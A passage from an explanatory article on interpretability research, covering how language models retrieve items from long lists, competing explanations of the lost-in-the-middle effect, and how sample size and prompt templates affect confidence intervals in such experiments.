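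Patching between prompts whose lists share no words would make position look like the only mechanism, even in a model that normally uses all three. When the team edited the original prompt to remove the word that the lexical or reflexive signal depends on, the model relied on position instead. That word would also be missing if they patched from a prompt about Tom, Sue, tea and ale into one about Pete, Ann, jam and pie.

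### Results across a list of 20

The team tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two of their ten binding tasks on every model and all ten on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main experiments used lists of 20 clauses, and some tasks had three items in each clause, such as a musician, a style and an instrument.

The output of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, followed the inserted position mainly near the ends of the list. For clauses in the middle, only about 20% of outputs matched the positional prediction, and the other two mechanisms contributed more. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its clause, the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last, and both contributed when it was in between. All nine models showed the same general pattern.

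The 20% figure understates the influence of position because it counts only exact matches. Many other outputs came from clauses close to the predicted one. If the activation pointed to clause 10, for instance, the model might retrieve a word from clause 9 or 12. The positional signal is imprecise in the middle of the list, and the lexical and reflexive signals help the model choose the right clause.

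The team then varied the number of clauses from 3 to 20 in two models. As the list grew, position became less reliable in the middle. Longer lists also contain more text, so the team added filler sentences to the shorter ones until they were as long as a list of 20 clauses. The results changed only slightly, which suggests that the number of clauses matters more than the number of tokens.

The earlier studies were therefore right about the prompts they used, but it would be a mistake to extend their conclusion to long lists. Researchers can confirm a mechanism only for the range of inputs they have tested. Even within that range, a test favours one mechanism over another only if the two predict different outputs.

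### A pointer or the answer itself

The pairs of prompts left it unclear whether a model that outputs "pie" after the patch followed a pointer to "pie" or whether the patched activation already contained the answer. In the second case, retrieval would already be over, so there would be no reflexive mechanism to explain.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, a food that does not appear in the original. If the activation contains the finished answer, patching it should make the model output "cod". If it contains a pointer, patching it should not produce "cod", because the model cannot find that word in the text.

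The model did not output "cod". This could also happen if the model suppressed any word missing from its prompt, so the team repeated the patch one layer later, after retrieval. This time the model did output "cod", which rules out general suppression.

The result is not quite independent, because the team had chosen the earlier layer as the last one at which a patch does not copy a retrieved answer. The more useful evidence is that the patch at that layer could produce the other prompt's answer only when that word was in the original list. In another experiment, blocking attention from the final token to the target word stopped the model from producing that word at this layer but not one layer later, which supports the same reading.

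### How well a mixture predicts the output

The team next combined the mechanisms in a formula. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The formula gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional prediction, with a width σ that can change along the list. Each of the other terms adds a fixed amount to exactly one clause, because "1{…}" is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each mechanism.

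For each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of the three clauses, the team ran 150 patches on Gemma-2-2B and averaged the probability the model gave to each of the 20 candidate answers. They used Jensen–Shannon similarity to measure how closely a formula matched these averages. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The columns show the answer's position in its clause.

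| Prediction for the music task | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

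On average, the mixture scores 0.95, a uniform guess 0.50 and the exact-position account 0.44. The exact-position account falls below the uniform guess partly because it puts all its probability on one clause, so it scores very poorly whenever the model chooses a neighbouring clause. It also has no fitted weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, it roughly tied with the uniform guess.

A fairer comparison is with the blurred version of position, which the team fitted to the data as it did the mixture. That version averages about 0.76, so adding the lexical and reflexive terms raises the score to 0.95, which is still a large improvement. The rows with one term missing also fit the earlier results, since the lexical term matters most when the answer comes last and the reflexive term when it comes first. But because these rows remove terms from the formula rather than signals from the language model, they show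 only which terms a good description needs.

The comparison was not blind, because the team chose the shape of each term after seeing how the model behaved. They fitted the weights on 70% of the 8,000 combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing, but all of the combinations came from the same task and the same 20 positions. The formula has only 44 fitted numbers for thousands of distributions, so it is unlikely to have overfit the data. Still, its score shows how well it predicts new combinations within that task, not how well weights from one task would predict another. Because the formula predicts averages, it also cannot show whether the model blends three signals on every prompt or relies on different ones on different prompts.

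### Longer texts and other models

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested the mechanisms in longer texts by inserting filler, such as "this is a known fact", between the clauses. They used Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task, with up to 500 tokens of filler between consecutive clauses. The pattern stayed much the same as the text grew about tenfold. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, even though the positional signal became more blurred. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

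The team suggests this could help explain why models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts. The test makes that plausible but covers only one small model and one task. For these texts, the team reports which words the model output after patching but gives no similarity score for the formula.

All nine of their models encode position with *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test on 22 models, again with lists of 20. Thirteen apply RoPE uniformly. The other nine are hybrids, which vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some.

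Position had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all 13 standard models, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in each of the nine hybrids. Enouen and Galhotra conclude that standard models rely primarily on position. This is true only if we compare the mechanisms one at a time, because in nine of the 13 the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together outweighed position. The least positional standard model was also close to the most positional hybrid, with ratios of positional outputs to the other two combined of 0.59 and 0.53.

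Models from different companies differ in much more than their position encoding. Enouen and Galhotra therefore examined three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. One uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. In the other two, half of the layers are local, so each token can attend only to a window of 128 tokens in those layers. One of these two models uses RoPE in every layer, and the other uses it only in the local layers.

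| | RoPE, no local layers | RoPE in all layers, half local | RoPE in local layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional outputs ÷ lexical and reflexive outputs | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy of a probe for the clause's place in the list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Score for finding one of four similar keys | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Score for returning several values | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |

The ratio fell only when the designers removed RoPE from the layers that can attend to the whole text. This is good evidence that position encoding affects which mechanism the model uses, and the same difference appeared after further training on longer texts. However, the comparison used one training run per design and one task, on which even the standard model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism. The probe results suggest that the shift occurs because the model represents the order of the clauses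 less clearly, but the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

The last two rows test the prediction that a model that relies on words more than position should be good at finding everything relevant and bad at choosing between similar entries. The model with RoPE only in its local layers fits this prediction. However, the model with RoPE in every layer, half of them local, also did worse than the standard model on similar keys, even though its outputs had not shifted away from position. The choice of mechanism therefore cannot be the only cause of such errors.

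These results limit how far we can generalize an explanation from one model to another that performs equally well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) demonstrates this with 30 small recurrent networks that all compute the parity of a binary sequence with 100% accuracy. The smallest group that carried the answer under patching had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

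Separating three hypotheses also does not guarantee that one is right. Across the 22 models, 6.5% to 43.2% of outputs matched neither the original answer nor any of the three predictions. Some of these probably came from a blurred positional signal, as in Gemma-2-2B. Enouen and Galhotra also tested three models that replace many of their attention layers with other components. In two of them, nearly half of the outputs fit none of the three mechanisms, and the study does not establish whether those models retrieve words in some other way.

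## Testing whether a position pattern is learned

A position-dependent pattern may be learned from the training data or follow from the network's design, and knowing how a trained model retrieves a fact doesn't show which. To find out, researchers can look for the pattern in a network before training, or train new networks on data they have chosen and see whether the pattern changes. They have done both for the best-known such pattern, the poor use of facts in the middle of a long text, and have reached different explanations.

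### The lost-in-the-middle effect

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document appeared. Models answered best when it was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle. Accuracy plotted against position was therefore U-shaped, and the effect became known as *lost in the middle*. People who memorise lists of words produce a similar curve. Psychologists call the advantage for items at the beginning *primacy* and the advantage for items at the end *recency*.

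Models released in 2026 can still be less accurate when a problem is in the middle of a long text, but how much less depends on the surrounding text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either at the end of a long text or in the middle. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. In texts of about 64,000 tokens, moving the problem to the middle lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small older model, from 94% to zero. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four newest models with two kinds of surrounding text.

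| Model | Other problems with solutions, 64,000 tokens | Other problems without solutions, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 |

Three of the four newer models lose almost no accuracy in the longer text, yet all four lose at least 20 points in a much shorter text full of unanswered problems. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. This suggests that the models often solved the wrong problem, a different failure from overlooking a fact. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their usual accuracy for problems in that position.

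Zhang and colleagues never put the problem at the beginning, so their results show that models do worse in the middle than at the end, but not whether they also do worse in the middle than at the beginning. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), large models usually favour the end over the beginning, although one of the paper's tests found the opposite. The pattern also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long texts, accuracy on questions about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle. But when models had to restore a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on surface overlap with neighbouring sentences.

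### Five proposed causes

Researchers have proposed five main causes of the U-shaped curve:

- *Training data.* Ordinary text may require recent information more often than older information, and a model may learn to favour the positions it most often needs.
- *Causal masking.* Because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, information from the first token can reach the last one through many intermediate tokens, while information from a late token has few routes.
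- *Residual connections.* Because layers add to the activation instead of replacing it, the last token keeps much of its own information.
- *Position encodings.* RoPE may weaken attention to distant tokens. Another method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance from each attention score, which directly favours recent tokens.
- *Attention sinks.* The weight that many heads put on the first token may help the model retrieve the beginning of the text.

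Each cause, acting alone, predicts something different.

| Cause | Before training | In a different architecture | With different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No pattern | Same pattern | Pattern follows the data |
| Causal masking | Beginning favoured | Primacy disappears if tokens can attend in both directions | Primacy remains |
| Residual connections | Last token favoured | Recency weakens if attention contributes more to each layer | Recency remains |
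| Position encodings | Recent tokens favoured with ALiBi, no effect with RoPE | Pattern changes with the encoding | Recency remains with ALiBi, may change with RoPE |
| Attention sinks | No pattern, if sinks form only during training | Primacy disappears in models without sinks | Primacy changes if the data change the sinks |

### Influence before training

An untrained network can't answer questions, so it has no retrieval accuracy to measure. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) instead measures *influence*, or how much a small change to a token's embedding changes the output at the last token. Testing an untrained network follows the same logic as the random-network baselines for probes.

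Before training, attention scores are all close to zero, so each token divides its attention about equally among itself and the tokens before it. Take a text of four tokens and a network of two layers, with attention only. In the second layer, the last token takes a quarter of its information from each of the four tokens. In the first layer, those tokens had taken 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of their information from the first token. The first token's influence on the last is therefore

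¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.521

The fourth token can influence the result only by attending to itself in both layers, which gives ¼ × ¼ = 0.063.

Now suppose that half of the signal in each layer passes through the residual connection. A quarter of the signal then skips attention in both layers, half goes through attention once, and a quarter goes through it twice. For the fourth token, this gives

¼ × 1 + ½ × ¼ + ¼ × 0.063 = 0.391

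| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Half through residual connections | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

Causal masking produces the left arm of the U and residual connections produce the right arm, without any training or position encoding. An earlier theory, in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), showed that masking favours early tokens more strongly as networks become deeper. That theory left out residual connections, so it predicted only the left arm.

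For a long text and H layers of attention without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence at a relative position x, which runs from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end:

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, then in a one-layer model without residual connections, every token has the same influence on the last one. With two layers, a token's influence relative to that uniform level is 2.30 a tenth of the way through the text, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 at nine tenths. Chowdhury describes the middle as a dead zone where influence shrinks with the factorial of the depth, but this is true only of the formula without residual connections. With residual connections, some of the signal goes through attention in just one layer, and this part comes equally from every token.

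In this theory, influence rises only at the last token. In the table, it falls from the first token to the third and jumps at the fourth. When a user asks about a set of documents, the last token usually belongs to the question, so a jump there can't explain why models use the last *document* better than a middle one.

### What changes with rotary encodings and with training

Chowdhury compared the theory's predictions with measurements from an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B on texts of 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured curves had a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation between the curves with and without RoPE was also 0.99. The curves for untrained GPT-2 Small and Medium, which use a different position encoding, had the same U shape.

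The result for RoPE follows from mathematics. RoPE rotates the two vectors that determine each attention score. Before training, these vectors point in random directions, and rotating them leaves them just as random, so RoPE has no systematic effect. In a trained network the vectors are no longer random, and RoPE can make a difference. The comparison therefore doesn't support Chowdhury's further conclusion that modifying RoPE only treats a symptom.

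Chowdhury then measured the pretrained version of the same network on 200 texts. The curve was still U-shaped, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury takes this as evidence that ordinary training does not overcome the original bias. The tenfold increase is equally consistent with training adding a position bias of its own.

Two other changes clearly came from training. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained network had spikes of influence at the boundaries and the untrained one did not. Training also widened the right arm of the curve from a single token to the last 10% to 15% of the text. If recency for whole documents depends on this wider arm, the part of the curve that matters to users is at least partly learned.

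The measure is less suitable for trained networks. To save computation, Chowdhury records how each embedding affects the *sum* of all the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the sum measures only the part of a change that doesn't affect the next-token prediction. Using the sum hardly affects the curve's shape in an untrained network, because a token's position scales its effect on all logits alike, but it may affect the shape in a trained one.

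Chowdhury also gives a reason why the bias should last. The gradients used to train a model are weakest for tokens in the middle, so the model should learn to use those tokens most slowly. However, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns from early or late tokens also affects the middle. Ordinary pretraining also scores a prediction after every token, so each token in the middle of a text is at some point the most recent one.

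In a training run of 100 steps, the middle did fall further behind the last token. But this run covered only about 205,000 tokens, whereas pretraining covers billions. Longer training can reduce the deficit. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that the model Hunyuan-A13B at first gave correct answers a much lower probability when the relevant fact was 30% to 80% of the way through the text, and that further training on long texts substantially reduced this problem. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how much of the initial bias remains after training.

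### Training from scratch on chosen recall tasks

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) intervened on the training data. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns. Because the nouns were random, only the task determined which positions the model needed.

| Task | What the model has to output | Result |
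|---|---|---|
| Free recall | The whole list, in any order | Near-perfect recall; output tends to start with the first items |
| Running span | The last n items, with n between 1 and 7 | Recall is higher for more recent items |
| Both together | The last n items, then the whole list | U-shaped recall in both GPT-2 models; almost perfect recall in Llama |

The recency in the second task follows from the training. If every n is equally likely, the model needs the last item on every trial and the seventh from the end on one trial in seven, and it never needs earlier items.

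Primacy is harder to explain by the data alone. Free recall requires every item equally, and the team shuffled the target lists, so nothing in the data favored starting with the first items. The models still started there, which points to the architecture as a cause. In the combined task, Llama started from both ends of the list, even though it recalled nearly everything.

Chowdhury found a U-shaped influence curve in untrained networks, including GPT-2 Small. After training on free recall, GPT-2 Small had near-perfect recall across the list. The initial curve therefore doesn't necessarily produce a U-shaped curve in accuracy, at least for lists of 64 items. Despite the near-perfect scores, the model could still have a weakness that would show up on longer lists.

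Salvatore and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task closer to ordinary text prediction. The model saw a list of symbols, then part of the list again, followed by blanks to fill in. Accuracy was near its maximum whether the blanks came from anywhere in the list or mostly from the end. When each trial included one question of each kind, both GPT-2 models had a clear U-shaped curve and Llama had a much weaker one.

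To test the role of architecture, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other networks on free recall. T5, whose encoder reads the list with attention in both directions, was about equally likely to start its output from any position and had a flat recall curve. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates an internal summary, showed strong primacy. They conclude that primacy requires both a task that demands recall of the whole list and a network that processes the list in order.

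The comparison supports this conclusion only weakly, because T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than the direction of attention. Primacy also appeared in the recurrent network, which has no causal attention, so Chowdhury's formula can't be the only explanation for primacy.

*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) found a similar result in Dream-7B, another bidirectional model, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words. The model retrieved facts perfectly from every position in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, twice the length it was trained on. In texts of 8,000 tokens or more, it favoured facts near its response, with no advantage for the beginning. The causal-masking account predicts this pattern, although Dream-7B also had a different training objective from ordinary language models.

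### Disrupting attention sinks

Salvatore and colleagues also intervened on the attention sinks of their trained models. They looked for heads that gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.8, then applied dropout to the entire attention layer containing each one.

In free recall, performance fell most at the first item but also fell across the rest of the list. In running span, the change was small and not statistically significant. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve and recalled less at every position, while Llama got worse only near the beginning.

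Disrupting whole layers is a crude intervention, and free recall may be more fragile because the model has to output 64 items instead of at most seven. Two controls make that explanation less likely. When the team disrupted attention at other positions in GPT-2 Small, recall fell only for nearby items. In the task with blanks, where the number of blanks doesn't depend on which part of the list is tested, the GPT-2 models again got worse only when they needed the whole list. But Llama was not significantly affected when the blanks came from anywhere in the list.

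The evidence therefore supports a role for attention sinks in recalling whole lists, at least in the GPT-2 models. It gives weaker support to the claim that sinks specifically cause primacy, because recall also fell for items far from the beginning of the list.

The training experiments show that a mixture of recall demands can produce a U-shaped curve in a causal model, but not that this happened in deployed models. Salvatore and colleagues chose the mixture themselves and did not measure how often real pretraining text requires information from the beginning, middle or end. They acknowledge that other mixtures could produce the same curve.

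### What else the architectural account needs

Whether masking and residual connections produce a U depends on how strongly each layer relies on attention. If we extend the four-token example to ten layers and half of the signal still passes through the residual connection in each layer, the influences are 0.874, 0.092, 0.025 and 0.009, and the recency effect disappears. If nine tenths of the signal passes through it, the influences are 0.250, 0.162, 0.129 and 0.459, and the U returns.

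Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore measured this balance in each layer of ten pretrained models. In their theory, a layer t mixes information between tokens according to

R = (1 − λₜ)I + λₜA

Here, I leaves each token's information in place, A moves information between tokens by attention, and λₜ is the share that attention contributes. Multiplying these mixtures over all layers gives a predicted influence curve. Causal masking shifts it towards the beginning, while stronger residual connections and encodings such as ALiBi shift it towards the end.

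The team compared predictions with measurements for ten models on three collections of text. They scored each prediction by the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a share of the text's length. For texts of 256 tokens, this distance averaged 0.09 with the measured balance, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half balance and 0.62 with attention alone. At 2,048 tokens, the measured balance still did best in every model, but the fixed balance was almost as accurate in the three ALiBi models with about 7 billion parameters (0.15 to 0.20, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the measured balance).

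Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence by the gradient of the predicted token's probability, which avoids the problem with summing the logits. They got similar results when they erased one embedding at a time and recorded how much the predicted token's logit changed.

The close fit does not show that the pattern is independent of training, because the team took the balance λₜ from trained models and, for models with RoPE, also used the trained attention patterns. Chowdhury raised this objection to an earlier version of the theory. The two studies complement each other, because one explains the curve at the start of training and the other describes how trained networks maintain it.

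The team also intervened in six models, multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2, and predicted how influence would shift at the first and last 26 tokens. All 24 predictions had the right direction, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 20 of them. The 24 tests are not independent, because weakening and strengthening attention in the same model are nearly mirror images. The predicted sizes were also too large. In MPT-7B, weakening attention was predicted to move 8.9 percentage points of influence to the last tokens but moved only 1.6 (0.5 to 2.8). This is still good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections affects influence in trained models.

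Even so, the forces in this theory don't guarantee a U. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample that satisfies all the assumptions of their theory about masking. The last token attends mostly to the middle one, and the middle one mostly to itself, so the influences of the first, middle and last tokens are about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, the opposite of a U.

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, state the missing conditions more fully:

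- For primacy, the effects that an early token has through different later tokens and layers must not cancel out, and the corresponding effects of middle tokens must be small enough.
- For recency, the score must depend mainly on outputs near the end, and the layers in between must not wash this advantage out. A prompt scored only on its final answer meets the first requirement. Ordinary pretraining, which scores every position equally, does not.
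- For a U, the contributions from attention and from residual connections must not cancel at the two ends.

An example shows why the third condition matters. Suppose the residual connections contribute 1, ½ and 1 at the beginning, middle and end, while attention contributes −1, ½ and −1. Influence is the square of the contribution, so the influence of each source alone is 1, ¼ and 1, which is U-shaped. Together they contribute 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle has any influence.

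Huan and Yuan also derive how training changes the curve. If m(p) is the share of total influence at position p, and r(p) is the relative rate at which training reduces influence there, then

rate of change of m(p) = m(p) × (average r − r(p))

A position gains share whenever training reduces its influence more slowly than average. This equation is the same for positions at the ends and in the middle, so whether training deepens or flattens the U depends on the data and the model. Huan and Yuan tested their ideas only on a simulated system with 48 positions, not on a trained language model.

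### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The architectural studies measure a token's influence, but the behaviour to be explained is retrieval accuracy. A token with a large influence can push the model towards a wrong answer, and even a small influence can be enough for the right one. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and retrieval to future work, and Huan and Yuan call for tests that measure both together in a small transformer.

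Such an experiment could use long lists of facts, each followed by a question about one of them. Researchers would train the same causal model from scratch on several versions of the data that differ only in which facts the questions are about: all of them equally, mostly recent ones, a mixture of the two, or mostly those in the middle. They would repeat the training with attention in both directions within the list, and with stronger and weaker residual connections, using several random starts per condition. The researchers would test every model on the same questions, spread evenly over the list and hard enough to keep accuracy below 100%. They would measure influence before training starts, then both influence and accuracy at regular intervals during training.

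The version of the data with questions mostly about the middle is the most informative. If the data determine the pattern, both the causal and the bidirectional model should become most accurate in the middle. If causal masking and residual connections impose a lasting bias, the causal model should remain less accurate there than the bidirectional one after the same training. If the architectures differ only with some versions of the data, that would mean the two causes interact, as Salvatore and colleagues propose.

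Researchers could then change the strength of attention in the trained models, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, and check whether accuracy changes at the same positions as influence. If it doesn't, the influence curve explains the behaviour poorly, even if a theory predicts the curve accurately.

For a deployed model, the nearest equivalent is to continue training it on long texts that require the model to use facts from the middle. Training a copy on the same amount of ordinary long text would separate the effect of position from the effect of extra training.

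## Judging small samples and wide confidence intervals

An experiment can use the right intervention and a good control but still include too few cases to support its conclusion. Suppose researchers ablate an attention head on 20 prompts and the model's answer changes on 14 of them (70%), while a matched control edit changes 8 answers out of 20 (40%). The difference is 30 percentage points.

If the researchers choose at random which prompts get which edit, no other property of the prompts can systematically favour the ablation. This removes the confounding that makes correlations hard to interpret, but sampling error remains. By chance, the prompts that got the ablation may include more of those whose answers change under almost any edit.

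### Two formulas, two verdicts

A confidence interval shows how far sampling error could have moved a result. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated studies, captures the true value 95% of the time. For a difference d between two rates p₁ and p₂, the simple interval is

d ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Here it is √(0.0105 + 0.0120) = 0.15, or 15 points, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 59.4 points.

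Newcombe's method starts with a separate interval for each rate, using Wilson's formula with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 48.1% to 85.5% for the ablation and 21.9% to 61.3% for the control. Calling the lower and upper limits l and u, Newcombe combines them as

lower limit = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

Newcombe's interval is −0.6 to 53.8 points, which includes zero. The simple interval excludes zero, so a paper using it could call the effect statistically significant. A conclusion that depends on the choice of formula is unreliable. On either calculation, the ablation might do almost nothing more than the control, or it might change over half of all answers.

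With 200 prompts per edit and the same two rates, the simple interval is 20.7 to 39.3 and Newcombe's is 20.4 to 38.8. The two intervals now nearly match, and both exclude small effects.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the simple formula for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 tests of each at four sizes from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. The simple formula also fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If an ablation changed all 20 answers, the simple interval would run from 100% to 100%, whereas Wilson's would run from 84% to 100%.

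For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and then updates on the data. For a difference between two rates, they recommend the Bayesian method because it is easier to program than Newcombe's. In the example, the Bayesian method gives a 97% probability that the ablation's true rate is higher than the control's, and a 95% interval for the difference that just includes zero. Their main simulations give this method an advantage because the true accuracies were drawn from the same distribution that the method assumes. The method still generally did no worse than the simple formula when they tried other distributions.

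All these calculations for the difference assume two separate sets of prompts. Researchers can usually make both edits on the same 20 prompts, and then the interval depends on how many prompts change answers under both. If all 8 prompts changed by the control are among the 14 changed by the ablation, the simple interval for paired data is about 9 to 51 points. If only 2 overlap, the fewest possible, it is about −10 to 70. Readers can't calculate this interval from a paper that reports only "14 of 20" and "8 of 20", because they also need the overlap.

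### What the researchers sampled

A confidence interval reflects only the variation among the items its formula treats as independent draws. These are usually prompts, but researchers often make them by filling a few sentence templates with different names. Prompts from the same template tend to give similar results, so each new one adds less information than a prompt from a new template.

If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only

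effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 200 prompts split evenly across 10 templates and a within-template correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 200 / 6.7, or about 30.

| Prompts | Templates | Effective sample when ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 33 |
| 200 | 100 | 154 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |

With 10 templates, adding prompts cannot raise the effective sample above 10 / 0.3, or about 33. In the example with 200 prompts per edit, an effective sample of 30 widens the interval from 21–39 points to about 6–54 points. If both edits use the same templates, the relevant correlation is between the differences that the edits produce. That correlation may be lower, because a template on which the model is easily disturbed affects the results of both edits.

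Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula on real data from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many versions. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, changing only the number of templates they came from, and recorded a small model's score.

| How Qiu drew the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Simple 95% intervals that contained the true score |
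|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.24 | 51% |

The simple interval had almost the same width in every row, so it did not reflect the growth in the standard deviation. With a within-template correlation of about 0.74, the formula predicts that the standard deviation should grow by a factor of 2.77 from the first row to the last. On held-out questions, it grew by a factor of 3.52. The prediction was too low mainly because drawing 100 templates uses up much of a small pool, which makes the first row unusually precise. A version of the formula that accounts for this predicted 3.49.

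Researchers can also estimate uncertainty by resampling whole templates, but this requires many templates. Qiu found that with 10 templates, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. In a similar test with 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one group to resample.

Templates matter for mechanisms as well as for the accuracy that Qiu measured. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common, so testing more sentences from one group would not have revealed the circuits in the other.

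### One model is a sample of one

Testing one model on thousands of prompts can measure an effect in that model very precisely but still give little evidence about other models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six identify the indirect object with at least 98.9% accuracy. On 2,048 pairs of prompts, the smallest set of heads that carried the answer had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. With a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

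The same formulas apply when models are the units. If researchers find a mechanism in the one model they test, Wilson's interval for the share of such models that have it is 21% to 100%. Finding it in five out of five models gives 57% to 100%, and the lower limit doesn't pass 80% until 16 out of 16. These figures assume that researchers draw models at random, which they rarely can. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that companies and research groups build models for their own purposes, so the available ones don't represent all possible models. The paper suggests the Pythia and OLMo 2 families for studies that need several seeds or training stages. Most circuit studies still examine one model, often at one stage of training, according to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026).

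Random controls are also samples. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated a random set of heads in Pythia 1B as a control and got 36.05%. Eight more random sets averaged 8%, so the original control was highly unusual. In OLMo 1B, the original control was typical. The paper recommends using at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

### 1.62 million trials and ten positions

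*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The study investigates how models report changes to their own activations. Each prompt lists ten words. The researchers either add a direction representing a concept to the activation at one word or change nothing, and the model has to name the altered position or answer "none". They identify "gate" heads, which influence whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads, which influence the position it names.

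To separate the two roles, the team patched the outputs of both groups of heads into a run with no added concept. The gate heads' outputs came from a run with the concept at one position, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with it at another. If the router heads select the position, the model should name the concept's position in the run their outputs came from.

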